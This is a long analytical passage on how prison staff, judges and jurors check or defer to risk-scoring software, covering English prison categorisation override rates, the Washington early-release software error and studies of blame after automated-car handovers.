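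HMPPS states that "there is always a human decision-maker involved" in categorisation, and that the estimate is never the sole basis for a decision. Both statements can be true even if staff approve every suggestion without checking it, because clicking "approve" counts as involvement and the suggestion draws on ten databases rather than one. Evidence of how often staff change the suggestion, how long they spend on it and which errors they catch would be more useful, but the record contains none. HMPPS plans to survey users every 18 months about how they use the estimates. These self-reports would be a start, although people are poor judges of how much a number has influenced them.

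### The plan to identify dangerous prisoners

In July 2025 the government announced that it would use AI to identify dangerous prisoners and put them under tighter supervision. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, a violence predictor would analyse factors such as age and past incidents and help officers move prisoners before trouble started.

This matches the description of the existing estimator, which was already in full use and had contributed to categorisation decisions since at least December 2023. The most striking part of the plan was therefore apparently this existing tool under a new name. Other parts of the plan had also begun. Software had scanned 8.6 million messages from 33,000 phones seized from prisoners, and trials of automatic note-taking had halved the time probation officers spent on notes. The ministry promised to link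 each offender's records across courts, prisons and probation, and the government planned to replace OASys with a new digital tool in 2026.

In April, HMPPS described the estimator mainly as a way to find prisoners who might benefit from support, and ruled out punitive decisions based solely on it. Three months later, ministers were presenting it as a way to put people under closer control. The number is the same for both purposes, but a wrong estimate harms a prisoner much more if it leads to a transfer than if it leads to a conversation with a support worker, so an officer should need more evidence before deciding on a transfer.

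### Twenty rejections among 269 prisoners

The best available figure for how often English prison staff disagree with the categorisation service comes from its first trial. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism obtained the ministry's evaluation, completed in August 2018, through a freedom of information request and reported it in *Prisoner risk algorithm could program in racism*. Staff rejected the suggested category for 20 of the 269 prisoners in the trial because of other evidence. If every prisoner received a suggestion, staff overrode 7.4 per cent of suggestions. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 11 per cent.

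If the same rate held today, staff would be changing about 3,700 of the 50,000 first classifications a year. The rate may be lower now. Staff in a trial know that someone is watching, and the novelty may make them check more carefully. The ministry has since rebuilt the tool, and if it is better, staff would have less to correct. Years of routine use might also make them less inclined to check.

The tool also made a mistake in the trial that matters more than the rate. It raised some prisoners to category C when they could have gone to open prisons. The ministry reviewed this, found it unnecessary, and promised to change the next version. Officers can correct individual cases like these, but someone has to look at many of them to see that the rule is wrong.

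The same applies to racial bias. By the Bureau's count, the new system raised the category of 5 of the 32 prisoners from ethnic minorities (16 per cent) and 16 of the 230 white prisoners (7 per cent). The ministry first concluded that there was no evidence of discrimination, then conceded that the sample was too small to tell. The concession was right, because even if ethnicity made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten. The ministry would have needed roughly 190 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference between 16 and 7 per cent.

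The Prison Reform Trust reports that a later official analysis found the service did not seem to have caused a small rise in racial disparities, but had not reduced them either. The charity suspects that the disparities come from earlier decisions and from intelligence that prisoners can't effectively challenge. Prison managers are supposed to check their own results for disparities. Dawson told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that even a moderately large prison may hold too few people from a given group for the figures to mean much, and he wanted headquarters to help governors interpret them.

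### Override rates in Catalonia and the United States

Catalonia has used a system called RisCanvi in its prisons since 2009. Staff assess each prisoner on up to 43 items, and an algorithm converts the answers into risk levels for outcomes such as violence in prison, reoffending and failure to return from leave. The results inform decisions about leave and parole. Staff may change a level if they give reasons. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm in only 3.2 per cent of cases.

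Some of the items, such as whether a prisoner has antisocial attitudes, require staff to use their own judgement. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is safer than his record suggests can express that view in the answers and then have no reason to override the result. A low override rate that looks like rubber-stamping may therefore mean that staff exercised their discretion earlier, where the override statistics don't show it. It may equally mean that they adjusted the answers to get the result they wanted, which would be worse than an open override because nobody has to justify the adjustment.

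American prisons mostly classify prisoners by points. Under the federal Bureau of Prisons' classification manual, a man with up to 11 points goes to a minimum-security prison, one with 12 to 15 to low security, 16 to 23 to medium, and 24 or more to high. Fixed rules can then change that level. For example, a man with 10 points but more than 20 years left to serve must normally go to at least a medium-security prison. Staff can also depart from the score for listed reasons. Departures required by a rule don't show whether staff use their judgement, so anyone comparing override rates has to leave them out.

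*Objective Prison Classification* (2004), James Austin and Patricia Hardyman's guidance for the US National Institute of Corrections, recommends that staff use their discretion to change between 5 and 15 per cent of results. The English trial falls inside this range and RisCanvi below it. A rate outside the range is a sensible reason for an inquiry, since a rate of 40 per cent would suggest that the points are wrong or that staff ignore them. But it would be a mistake to treat the range as a target, because a manager could reach 5 per cent by telling staff to change a few categories each month.

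### Why the same rate can mean opposite things

A low override rate fits an accurate tool, but also an officer who fears the consequences of disagreeing or has no time to look. Let e be the share of suggestions that are wrong, s the share of wrong suggestions that the officer changes, and f the share of correct suggestions that the officer changes by mistake. Then

override rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f.

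An outsider who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. The table shows three invented prisons that each handle 1,000 prisoners and have the same override rate as the English trial. For simplicity, it assumes that changing a wrong suggestion always produces the right category.

| | Good tool, careful staff | Poor tool, timid or hurried staff | Good tool, staff with poor judgement |
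|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 80 | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 72 | 60 | 10 |
| Correct suggestions spoiled | 2 | 14 | 64 |
| Overrides | 74 (7.4%) | 74 (7.4%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Wrong categories in the end | 10 | 254 | 104 |

In the first prison, staff remove almost all the errors. In the prison with the poor tool, a quarter of the prisoners still end up in the wrong category. In the prison where staff have poor judgement, their review doubles the number of errors. All three prisons could truthfully report that staff review every suggestion and reject about one in fourteen.

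There is reason to suspect that officers in England are both too cautious and too hasty. An officer who lowers a prisoner's category and turns out to be wrong may have to explain an escape. Thomas and Glazzard argue in *Prison Categorisation Policy in the United Kingdom* that the policy creates an unmanageable workload for staff. Theirs is an opinion article, and Scott Thomas is serving a life sentence, so it describes the process from a prisoner's point of view and does not measure staff working hours. HMPPS said in 2021 that the service saved staff time overall because it filled in parts of the form and left out irrelevant questions. Both could be right if managers used the time saved to give each officer more cases. In any event, officers can approve a partly completed form more quickly than they can question it.

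### Telling a careful officer from a hurried one

The most direct test is to plant errors. The prison service could take old cases in which a panel of experienced staff agreed on the right category, change the system's suggestion in some of them, and mix them all into officers' ordinary work. A block would stop these test cases from affecting real prisoners. The share of planted errors that officers correct gives s, and the share of unaltered suggestions that they change gives f. With 100 planted errors, the estimate of s would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish a prison where officers catch 90 per cent of errors from one where they catch 20 per cent.

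The errors should include suggested levels that are too high and levels that are too low. A hurried officer will miss both kinds, while a timid one will catch those that are too low, which could lead to an escape, and let through those that are too high. If officers correct 80 per cent of the levels that are too low but only 15 per cent of those that are too high, they can evidently read the file, so more training in how to read it is unlikely to help much. Managers would have to change what happens to an officer who takes a reasonable risk.

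The countersigning manager needs the same test. If the officer and manager each catch 20 per cent of errors independently, 64 per cent still get through. If the manager only checks that the officer has filled in the box for reasons, 80 per cent get through, and the second signature only adds another person who can be blamed, without reducing errors.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created a test like this. Staff there who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score that helps them decide whether to investigate. For a time the system miscalculated some inputs and displayed wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were more likely to go against the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right, even where they needed a supervisor's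 approval to do so. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they used other information, including what the caller had just told them. This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in ordinary work, but a prison officer who has only the file lacks the extra source of information that call staff have.

Time per case is easier to measure because the service could log when an officer opens a case and when they approve it. A median of 90 seconds for a 40-page file would be strong evidence that officers aren't reviewing the files properly, but a median of 40 minutes would prove little, since officers may leave files open while doing other work. The figure is more useful in combination with planted errors. Managers could give a randomly chosen group of officers half as many cases. If that group catches far more errors, lack of time was the problem, but if the extra time makes no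 difference, something else was the cause.

A prison service can also ask officers, in a random sample of cases, to choose a category before they see the software's suggestion. If officers who choose first differ from the software in 25 per cent of cases, but those who see the suggestion first change it in only 7 per cent, the suggestion is altering their judgement in many cases. The effect may be for the better, so the sample has to include some cases where the right category is known.

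The last method, and the hardest to get right, is to follow what happens to prisoners after staff accept or override a suggestion. If officers raise a man's security category and he behaves well, he may have been safe all along, or the tighter security may have prevented him from misbehaving.

California got around this problem with an experiment. It randomly assigned men whose scores called for level III, the second-highest of four security levels, to either a level III prison or a level I prison, the lowest. Scott Camp and Gerald Gaes reported in *Criminogenic Effects of the Prison Environment on Inmate Behavior* (2005) that the 561 men they studied were about equally likely to misbehave in either. In a follow-up of 264 men, *Unintended Consequences* (2009), those sent to level III returned to prison after release at a rate 31 per cent higher than those sent to level I. For men like these,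 too high a security level appears to have done harm without improving order. The samples are small, and the results can't be extended to the most dangerous prisoners, who would not be assigned at random. But they undermine the assumption that an officer who is unsure can always choose a higher level without risk.

A less drastic version would suit England. When an officer and a countersigning manager honestly disagree about whether a prisoner belongs in category B or category C, the prison service could choose at random and compare the results after a year. Prisoners' lawyers would object, with some reason, to deciding a man's conditions by lot. But leaving the decision to whichever manager is on duty is not obviously fairer, and the service learns nothing from it.

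### Whether people who see risk scores make better decisions

Most of the research is about American judges, who see risk scores when they set bail or pass sentence. Judges are more independent than prison officers, work in public and hear from a defence lawyer, so they should find it easier to disagree with a score.

The newest large study, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, uses a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail. In about 1,900 cases, a procedure equivalent to chance determined whether the judge saw a score that predicts missed court dates and new crimes. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the score automatically or letting a large language model decide would have produced worse decisions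 than the judge's own. The language model was an older one, so its result is a poor guide to today's systems. The result for the score is more likely to still apply, because such scores are simple sums of points that have changed little.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, reports much less favourable results from a study of bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, while the others overreacted to striking details.

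These two results conflict less than they seem to, because one study compares all of a county's decisions with a fairly crude score, while the other examines only overrides of a stronger statistical model, judge by judge. Together they make the average override a poor basis for policy, because an average can hide a few people who are very good at overriding.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found another reason for disagreement in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), a study of sentencing in Virginia. The state gave judges a score meant to identify low-risk offenders who could safely avoid prison. The score influenced judges' decisions, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell overall. One cause was that the score rates young people as high risk because they reoffend more, whereas judges tend to think they deserve leniency. Overriding the score for young people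 made the predictions worse but may have made the sentences fairer.

Prison officers have less room for leniency than judges do. HMPPS requires categorisation decisions to rest "on risk factors alone", so an officer who places a 22-year-old in a lower category out of sympathy is breaking the policy. The prisoner's youth also raises his score on the violence estimator. Researchers could therefore judge overrides in English prisons mainly by how well they match the real risk, which they could not do in a court.

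A recommendation can also change decisions by protecting the decision-maker from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Alex Albright used a change in Kentucky's rules to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. Judges became more lenient in borderline cases when the system explicitly recommended leniency. Her explanation is that judges risk less blame for a mistake because they can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. In a prison, this could work in a prisoner's favour. A timid officer who would never choose category D unprompted may accept it if a computer recommends it, but would be very unlikely to choose D if the computer recommended C.

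When officials override a risk classification, they tend to raise it. Thomas Cohen, Bailey Pendergast and Scott VanBenschoten studied overrides by American federal probation officers in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016). The officers changed about one classification in ten, almost always to a higher risk level. That rate is in the middle of the recommended range, but the changes made the classifications worse at predicting reoffending. Many involved sex offenders, whose new offences are rare but attract outrage, so the officers may have been weighing how bad a new crime would be, while the researchers counted how often one occurred.

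The same risk information can also affect decisions differently depending on who is being judged. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a fictional case in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020). Adding risk information cut the likelihood of a prison sentence from about 60 to 44 per cent when the defendant was relatively well off, and raised it from about 46 to 61 per cent when he was poor. Judges apparently found the same information reassuring about the wealthier man but alarming about the poorer one. They may decide real cases differently, but a planted-error test for prisons could borrow the design by changing only the prisoner's name or background.

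The closest research to prison classification is *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2024), a study built on RisCanvi. Manuel Portela, Carlos Castillo and colleagues asked members of the public, students and professionals, some of whom used RisCanvi at work, to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Participants made a prediction, saw the result from a machine-learning version of the tool, and could then revise their answer. Seeing the result made every group more accurate, and the professionals did better than the public. They didn't want a fully automatic system, but they valued the tool for training and for checking difficult cases. The experiment shows that staff can combine their judgement with a score when they have no reason to fear it, since nobody's freedom depended on their answers.

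The English service instead asks officers to start from the computer's suggestion. Having them record their own judgement first would cost little and would show what each officer thought before seeing the suggestion. Finding out which officers are good at overriding would take longer. An officer who classifies 100 new prisoners a year and changes 7 per cent of the suggestions overrides only seven, far too few to judge anyone by, so a prison would have to collect several years of decisions or rely on planted errors.

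## Correcting a wrong prison decision before harm follows

Even careful officers will put some prisoners in the wrong category, and the harm depends largely on how long the mistake lasts. A prison service has months to find the mistake, while a driver has seconds, but it can still be too late. Correcting the category doesn't give a man back the year he spent in a closed prison when he should have been in an open one, and someone released too early may hurt somebody within a week.

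### When staff look at a category again

HMPPS last revised its categorisation policy in April 2025, and the Ministry of Justice's *Prison and Probation Policy Frameworks* (2026), an official index updated in June, still listed that version as current. The policy's review intervals differ slightly from those in the guide for prisoners. Staff must review a man serving a fixed-length sentence in a closed prison every 12 months until he is within three years of his earliest release, and every six months after that. They normally consider the category of prisoners serving life and other indeterminate sentences at sentence planning reviews. Young offender institutions need not hold routine reviews until a prisoner is about to turn 21.

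Under the policy, staff must hold an early review if new information suggests that a prisoner is too dangerous for his current prison. If he seems to have become much less dangerous, for instance by finishing a course on his offending, they should consider an early review but don't have to hold one.

Routine reviews can also be delayed. Staff need an up-to-date OASys assessment to complete one, and the prison's head of offender management may allow a delay if the assessment is out of date or the security department is slow to send its intelligence. Staff have to tell the prisoner the reason, but the rules on these delays set no maximum length.

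The prisoner can send in his views before a review and complain after it, normally within 28 days. A manager may then order a new decision, for example if staff overlooked relevant information or relied on something untrue. Someone senior to the person who approved the first decision usually makes the new one. To prepare his case, the prisoner can ask for a copy of the assessment, which he should get within three working days. If staff withhold intelligence that was critical to the decision, they must describe it in enough detail for him to respond.

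Correction is slower in category A, which is for prisoners whose escape would be highly dangerous. The rules are in *The Review of Security Category* (2013, last revised March 2025), an instruction from HMPPS's predecessor, NOMS. Headquarters normally confirms the category about three months after sentence. The next review comes two years later, with yearly reviews after that. The prisoner has four weeks to comment on the reports before a panel at the prison makes a recommendation. If the panel wants to keep him in category A and the headquarters team agrees, the review can end there.

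To lower the category, the deputy director for high-security prisons or a delegate must make a further decision, based on convincing evidence that the man would be much less likely to reoffend if he escaped. If everyone below the deputy director recommends no change, the deputy director may not see the case for five years. The deputy director can hold an oral hearing, and can grant an early review in exceptional circumstances, such as a serious decline in the prisoner's health. Oral hearings used to be very rare, but staff were told in a 2014 revision to expect more of them.

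### Where the prisoner waits

A self-driving car can often stop when its software cannot resolve a situation. Prisons have no neutral equivalent, because the prisoner has to be held somewhere while staff decide. Waiting in high security harms him if he doesn't belong there, while wrongly keeping him in low security may harm other prisoners, staff or the public.

In England and Wales, how quickly a prisoner is transferred depends on whether he is moving to a more or less secure prison. When staff conclude that a man in an open prison has become too dangerous for it, they usually transfer him quickly and may complete the decision afterwards. A man they judge safe enough for a less secure prison waits until a place there comes free. If he has left category A, he may also have to remain in a high-security prison for a set period.

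Moving a prisoner first and deciding later makes sense in an emergency, because an assault can't be undone. It is harder to defend as a general rule, because unnecessary security also does harm, though more slowly and less visibly. In the California experiment, men sent to the higher security level were more likely to return to prison after release. HMPPS warns staff that a disappointing category decision can lead to self-harm or suicide, and Thomas and Glazzard write that the policy makes prisoners anxious.

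The prison service runs a scheme with the opposite default, under which staff presume that some men belong in category D as their release approaches. The *TPRS36 operational guidance* (2025) widened the scheme in June 2025, so that it now applies up to 36 months before a prisoner's conditional release date. Staff therefore need a reason to keep a man in a closed prison, rather than a reason to move him out. This presumption suits only a group whose risk is low on average, because some dangerous men will benefit from it too. The scheme is temporary, pending wider changes to the policy.

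### How long a mistake lasts

Suppose, as an illustration, that each yearly review catches a wrong category with probability p, whatever happened at earlier reviews. A wrong placement then lasts 1/p years on average. If p is one half, 100 wrong placements add up to 200 prisoner-years, because all 100 prisoners spend a first year in the wrong place, 50 spend a second, 25 a third, and so on.

The table varies the assumptions. All the probabilities are invented, and it ignores the fact that sentences end.

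| Reviews | Chance of catching a mistake | Average duration | Cost of 100 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 50% | 2 years | 200 prisoner-years |
| Every six months | 50% | 1 year | 100 prisoner-years |
| Every six months, but rushed | 25% | 2 years | 200 prisoner-years |
| After two years, then yearly, as in category A | 50% | 3 years | 300 prisoner-years |
| Yearly | 90% for half the mistakes, 10% for the rest | 5.6 years | 556 prisoner-years |

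Reviewing twice as often does not help if each review is half as effective. The last row is the most worrying because the first review still catches 50 of the 100 mistakes, so staff who tracked only that figure would notice nothing unusual. But the hard mistakes last ten years on average, and many of the prisoners affected would finish their sentences before the mistake was corrected. A mistake is likely to be hard to catch when it rests on a false statement in the file that every reviewer reads and believes.

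### Washington's early releases

In Washington State, a mistake in a formula went unnoticed for ten years, and staff then took three more to correct it. Some prison sentences there include an enhancement, which is extra time added to the base sentence for something like using a gun. For most crimes, prisoners can earn up to a third off the base sentence through good behaviour, work and study, but they must serve every day of the enhancement. In July 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the Department of Corrections was wrongly denying some of these prisoners credit they had earned in county jail before sentencing.

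The department reprogrammed its computer to comply, probably by March 2003, and got the sum wrong. The Washington Governor's Office's *Department of Corrections* (2016), an inquiry by two former federal prosecutors, sets out the error. Let B be the base sentence in days, J the days already served in jail, and G the credit earned there. For a prisoner who could earn a third off,

correct credit = G + (B − J − G)/3

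credit given = G + (B − G)/3.

The program did not subtract the days already served, so people left prison early by a third of the time they had already spent in jail. In the inquiry's example, a man with a base sentence of 1,490 days had spent 138 days in jail and earned 69 days' credit. He would have left prison 46 days too soon. A human check would not have caught the error, because staff working by hand would have used the same formula.

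In early December 2012, the father of a stabbing victim called the department because his son's attacker, Curtis Robinson, was due for release sooner than the family expected. A victim services employee did the calculation himself and found that the correct date was 45 days later.

On 7 December a state lawyer, Ronda Larson, advised the department to correct Robinson's date by hand and leave everyone else's until programmers had repaired the software. She reasoned that after ten years, a few more months would make little difference. In the same memo, she warned that the state would probably lose a lawsuit if it released Robinson early and he killed his victim. She copied in her supervisor, who later did not remember the message. The department followed her advice, although after earlier software errors it had typically calculated dates by hand until the repair was done.

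| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2012 | Wendy Stigall, the records manager, asks the IT group to repair the software |
| 3 April 2013 | After three months spent assessing the job, which staff estimate at 36 hours' work, IT approves it and schedules it for 13 September |
| April 2013 to November 2015 | IT postpones the repair 16 times |
| 3 November 2015 | Full-scale work begins, a day after Stigall raises the matter with a new head of IT |
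| 15 to 17 December 2015 | The head of the department learns of the error, and then the governor, Jay Inslee |
| 22 December 2015 | Inslee tells the public and halts the affected releases until staff have calculated each date by hand |
| 12 January 2016 | Programmers finish the repair |

Inslee announced that the state had released more than 3,000 people early. The inquiry's figures point to a slightly lower total, with about 1,620 up to December 2011 and 1,137 in the next four years. For the later period, the Washington State Department of Corrections' *Sentencing calculation error 2015* puts the average error at 59 days. Thirty people had arrests or charges, some for minor offences, dating from days when they should have been in prison. Most of those released early did not have to return, because the department credited them with their time in the community.

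Two people died, including Ceasar Medina, 17. According to Davis Law Group, the family's lawyers, Medina was visiting his uncle at a business in Spokane on 26 May 2015 when a man the state had released early shot him. The Spokesman-Review's *Mother of slain Spokane teenager files $5 million claim against state* reports that his mother filed the claim less than a day after Inslee announced the inquiry's findings. The firm says the family settled for $3.25 million.

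Robert Jackson left prison on 10 August 2015, almost four months before his correct release date of 6 December, according to ABA Journal's *Inmate released early due to computer glitch is charged with vehicular homicide*. On 11 November, eight days after work on the repair resumed, he crashed a car, fatally injuring his girlfriend, Lindsay Hill. Associated Press (2017) reports that he was convicted of vehicular homicide and that a claim was filed against the state on behalf of Hill's two sons. If the department had kept to its September 2013 schedule, both men should still have been in prison on those days.

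### Why three years were not enough

The department had until each prisoner's release date to recalculate that date by hand, and it could have done so in nearly every case without changing the software. The inquiry heard that a hand calculation took five to ten minutes in a simple case and several hours in a complex one. About 1,530 people with the relevant kind of sentence left prison in the four years to December 2015. If three quarters of them left after the warning and each calculation took an hour, the work would have taken about 1,150 hours over three years, or roughly one working day a week.

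Nobody did it, partly because everyone who knew of the problem could assume somebody else was dealing with it. The man who took the father's call and the records manager at Robinson's prison both thought the error had been fixed. Stigall told her superiors within days, and the inquiry praised her for that but faulted her for waiting almost three years before challenging the delays. Two managers who received her emails did not remember them.

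The IT group largely gave priority to whoever complained loudest. The manager who kept postponing the repair couldn't explain why, in part because he had kept no record of his reasons. The department also relied mainly on one outside programmer for complex sentencing repairs, and his paternity leave in 2015 delayed the work further.

The investigators recommended that staff calculate dates by hand as soon as anyone finds such an error. They also wanted any further delay to require a supervisor's approval once a repair had missed a fixed deadline. This rule would have forced a supervisor to look at the problem long before the sixteenth postponement.

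The investigators found no evidence that Inslee or either of the two most recent heads of the department had known about the error before December 2015. A Republican panel in the state Senate disagreed and held Inslee, a Democrat, and the former corrections secretary Bernie Warner responsible for the delay, according to La Corte (2016), in *Senate Republicans blame Inslee for release of prisoners*. Both sides had a political interest, since Inslee had hired the investigators and the senators were his opponents. Larson resigned in February 2016, as did Warner's successor, Dan Pacholke, who had been in the job for about two months when he learned of the error.

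### Prisoners held too long

Mistakes that keep someone locked up too long are less likely to prompt a call from a victim's family. The prisoner will probably notice, but he has to persuade someone to act. KERA News' *People kept in East Texas jail past release date settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ladarion Hughes was still in jail in Smith County, Texas, 27 days after he could have left. A campaigner said that nobody, including his court-appointed lawyer, would listen to Hughes, and that the jail released him on the day her group called a state representative.

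More than 100 people shared the resulting $1.5 million settlement, according to CBS News' *Former inmates win $1.5 million settlement*. The cause was the county's reliance on a paper system with no deadlines and no way to give priority to people close to release, according to the description of the lawsuit in SMU's *Deason Center Attorneys Secure $1.5M For Overdetained Texans*.

Software can have the same effect. In February 2021 the Phoenix radio station KJZZ reported that Arizona's prison software could not apply a 2019 law that let some prisoners earn earlier release by completing programmes. Whistleblowers said hundreds of people were being held too long while staff tried to work out by hand who qualified. Washington found another fault about four years after its early-release scandal. O'Sullivan and Brunner report in *Corrections agency discovers sentence calculation problem* that it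 affected people who had returned to prison after breaking the terms of their supervision. The state had released some too early and held others too long, and staff had to review as many as 3,500 cases.

A program that works correctly can still apply a disputed rule. In 2022, Virginia's attorney general advised that a new law on sentence credits excluded more prisoners than expected. Prison Legal News' *$1.6 Million Class-Action Settlement for Virginia Prisoners Subjected to Delayed Release* reports that 53 of them later sued and settled for $1,599,694, or about $30,000 each. The Texas settlement came to less than $15,000 a person. A death is a greater loss than extra weeks or months in prison, but payments of this size give a prison service much more reason to fear releasing one person early than holding one person late.

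Long waits can become routine. InvestigateWest's *Washington prisons delayed nearly a third of all inmate release dates* covers a single year and describes a man who was waiting for a county court to post his sentencing documents. Prisoners had earned these earlier release dates through credits, so a delay did not always mean that the state had held someone beyond the court's maximum sentence. The delays did undermine the incentive that the credits were meant to provide.

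### False information that stays on file

A false statement about a prisoner's character or associates is much harder to disprove than a wrong release date, which can be checked against the law and a calendar. In England and Wales, such a statement may remain in OASys for years. In one week of January 2025, staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments, according to official figures obtained by Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation.

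Mistakes in OASys can spread from one score to another. A basic reoffending score uses facts such as age, sex and the number of previous convictions or other sanctions. Two further scores, for general and for violent reoffending, combine that score with an officer's answers about matters such as temper, drug use and attitudes. If the number of previous convictions is wrong, all three scores may be wrong.

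Prisoners told Statewatch about records that listed the wrong offence, too many offences, or facts about a co-defendant. Several from ethnic minorities said assessors had labelled them gang members without evidence. One man who challenged an increase in his risk score said staff responded by accusing him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct that resembles the original crime. A former prisoner, Sobanan Narenthiran, said staff often dismiss concerns unless a lawyer presses them.

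These are the accounts of a few people, collected by an organisation that campaigns against such profiling, so they can't show how common the errors are. Separately, an official evaluation found that the scores were less accurate for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones, and that offenders as a whole reoffended less often than the scores predicted.

HMPPS allows prisoners to see their OASys assessment before a category review, and a factual error is a ground for a fresh decision. But its rules on challenging a category do not require anyone to correct the OASys entry itself, so a prisoner can win his challenge and the next officer can still read the same false statement a year later.

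Since December 2024, the government has been testing Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths, the planned replacement for OASys. If staff copy old assessments into it without checking them, they will copy the errors too. Asking each prisoner to check his record before staff copy it would catch some errors, if someone has the time and authority to investigate what he disputes.

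## Assigning liability for a crash after a late handover

After a crash in which a car gave its driver too little time to take over, someone has to divide the cost among the driver, the manufacturer and their insurers. In the United States a jury often does this, so ordinary people's views on who deserves the blame can shift millions of dollars from one party to another.

### How people divide blame between a driver and a car

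Researchers usually study this by asking people to judge short descriptions of invented crashes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame each driver deserved and how much each had caused the death.

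When only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed that one heavily, whether it was a person or a machine. When a self-driving car and the person supervising it both failed to act, people blamed the car less than the person. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports average scores of 73 for the person and 57 for the car in an experiment with 786 Americans. When the supervisor was a second machine that made the same mistake, the car scored 68.

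A human supervisor whose partner was also human scored 74 for blame, so sharing the car with a machine hardly changed the blame on the person. But it cut the blame on the machine by about 11 points, although the machine behaved in exactly the same way. In court, that reduction would cost the driver money, because shares of fault have to add up to 100 per cent. Scores of 73 for the driver and 57 for the machine correspond to a split of 56 to 44.

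The direction of this effect is better established than its size. People blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine in two of the experiments, 11 points more in another, and only 2.6 points more in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however hard the situation was. But it compared an automated vehicle with a person driving a car, whereas Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both had failed. People seem quite willing to blame a machine when there isn't also a human to blame.

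### Blaming drivers who could not have coped

In those stories, both drivers could have prevented the death. For *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the lawyer and psychologist Joseph Avery gave 30 Americans eligible for jury service sixteen accounts of crashes that followed a request for the driver to take over. The accounts varied in how much practice the driver had, how hard the situation was, and whether the crash came moments after the handover or half an hour later. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

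The average was 12.5, and none of the sixteen crashes averaged above 28. Avery got similar results when he replaced "the AI" with its developers (12.5) or the company that made it (15.4), using a new group of 30 people each time. Another 35 people gave similar answers whether he asked about fault, legal liability or "proximate cause", the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to make someone liable. He calls this pattern fumble bias, after the American football term for dropping the ball.

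These scores don't measure shares of damages. A single scale makes people choose a side, while Awad and colleagues let them blame both drivers heavily, which probably explains part of the difference. Avery's introduction also described the AI as proven in testing. Blaming the driver was reasonable in the crashes half an hour after the handover, but the low scores for crashes within moments of it are harder to defend.

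People might blame such drivers simply because they overestimate what a driver can do. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested this with 250 people, 50 for each of five stories. In every story, a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to prevent a crash. In one story, the driver had been watching the road. In the other four, the driver had been looking away to use the car's screen or daydreaming, either briefly or for longer.

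Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. They still held the driver mainly responsible, rating the car about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower on a 100-point scale. They rated distracted drivers around 10 points more responsible, with no measurable reduction for being less able to avoid the crash. Participants blamed drivers who chose to read the news and drivers whose minds wandered about equally. That is reasonable for the drivers who read the news but harder to justify for the others, because long supervision makes minds wander.

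### Whether an explanation helps

If jurors underestimate how badly people cope with handovers, an expert witness or the trial judge could explain this to them. Avery tested whether such an explanation changes how people assign fault, using a different kind of handover in which an AI recommended a very high bail for a Black defendant and a judge followed the recommendation. The 40 participants who received no explanation averaged 38 on the scale, where 0 meant that the judge was definitely at fault. Another 40 first read about research showing that handovers put the person who receives them at a disadvantage, and they averaged 49, almost exactly equal fault.

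This evidence is encouraging but limited. The groups were small, the difference was barely statistically significant, and opinions varied more among those who had read the explanation, so it may have made some people harsher. The explanation also said plainly that handovers set people up to fail, which is closer to testimony from an expert witness for the driver than to a judge's neutral instruction. Equal fault is also not necessarily the right answer.

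Nobody has shown that the explanation works for cars, and Beckers and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it does. Their participants already knew that the driver was less able and blamed him anyway. Avery suggests that his text worked by making the machine look more like the cause of the harm. If so, a lawyer defending a driver should spend less time on how hard it was to react and more on what the manufacturer could have built differently.

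Jurors who blame the software also face the problem that it can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping call or deleted business files. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

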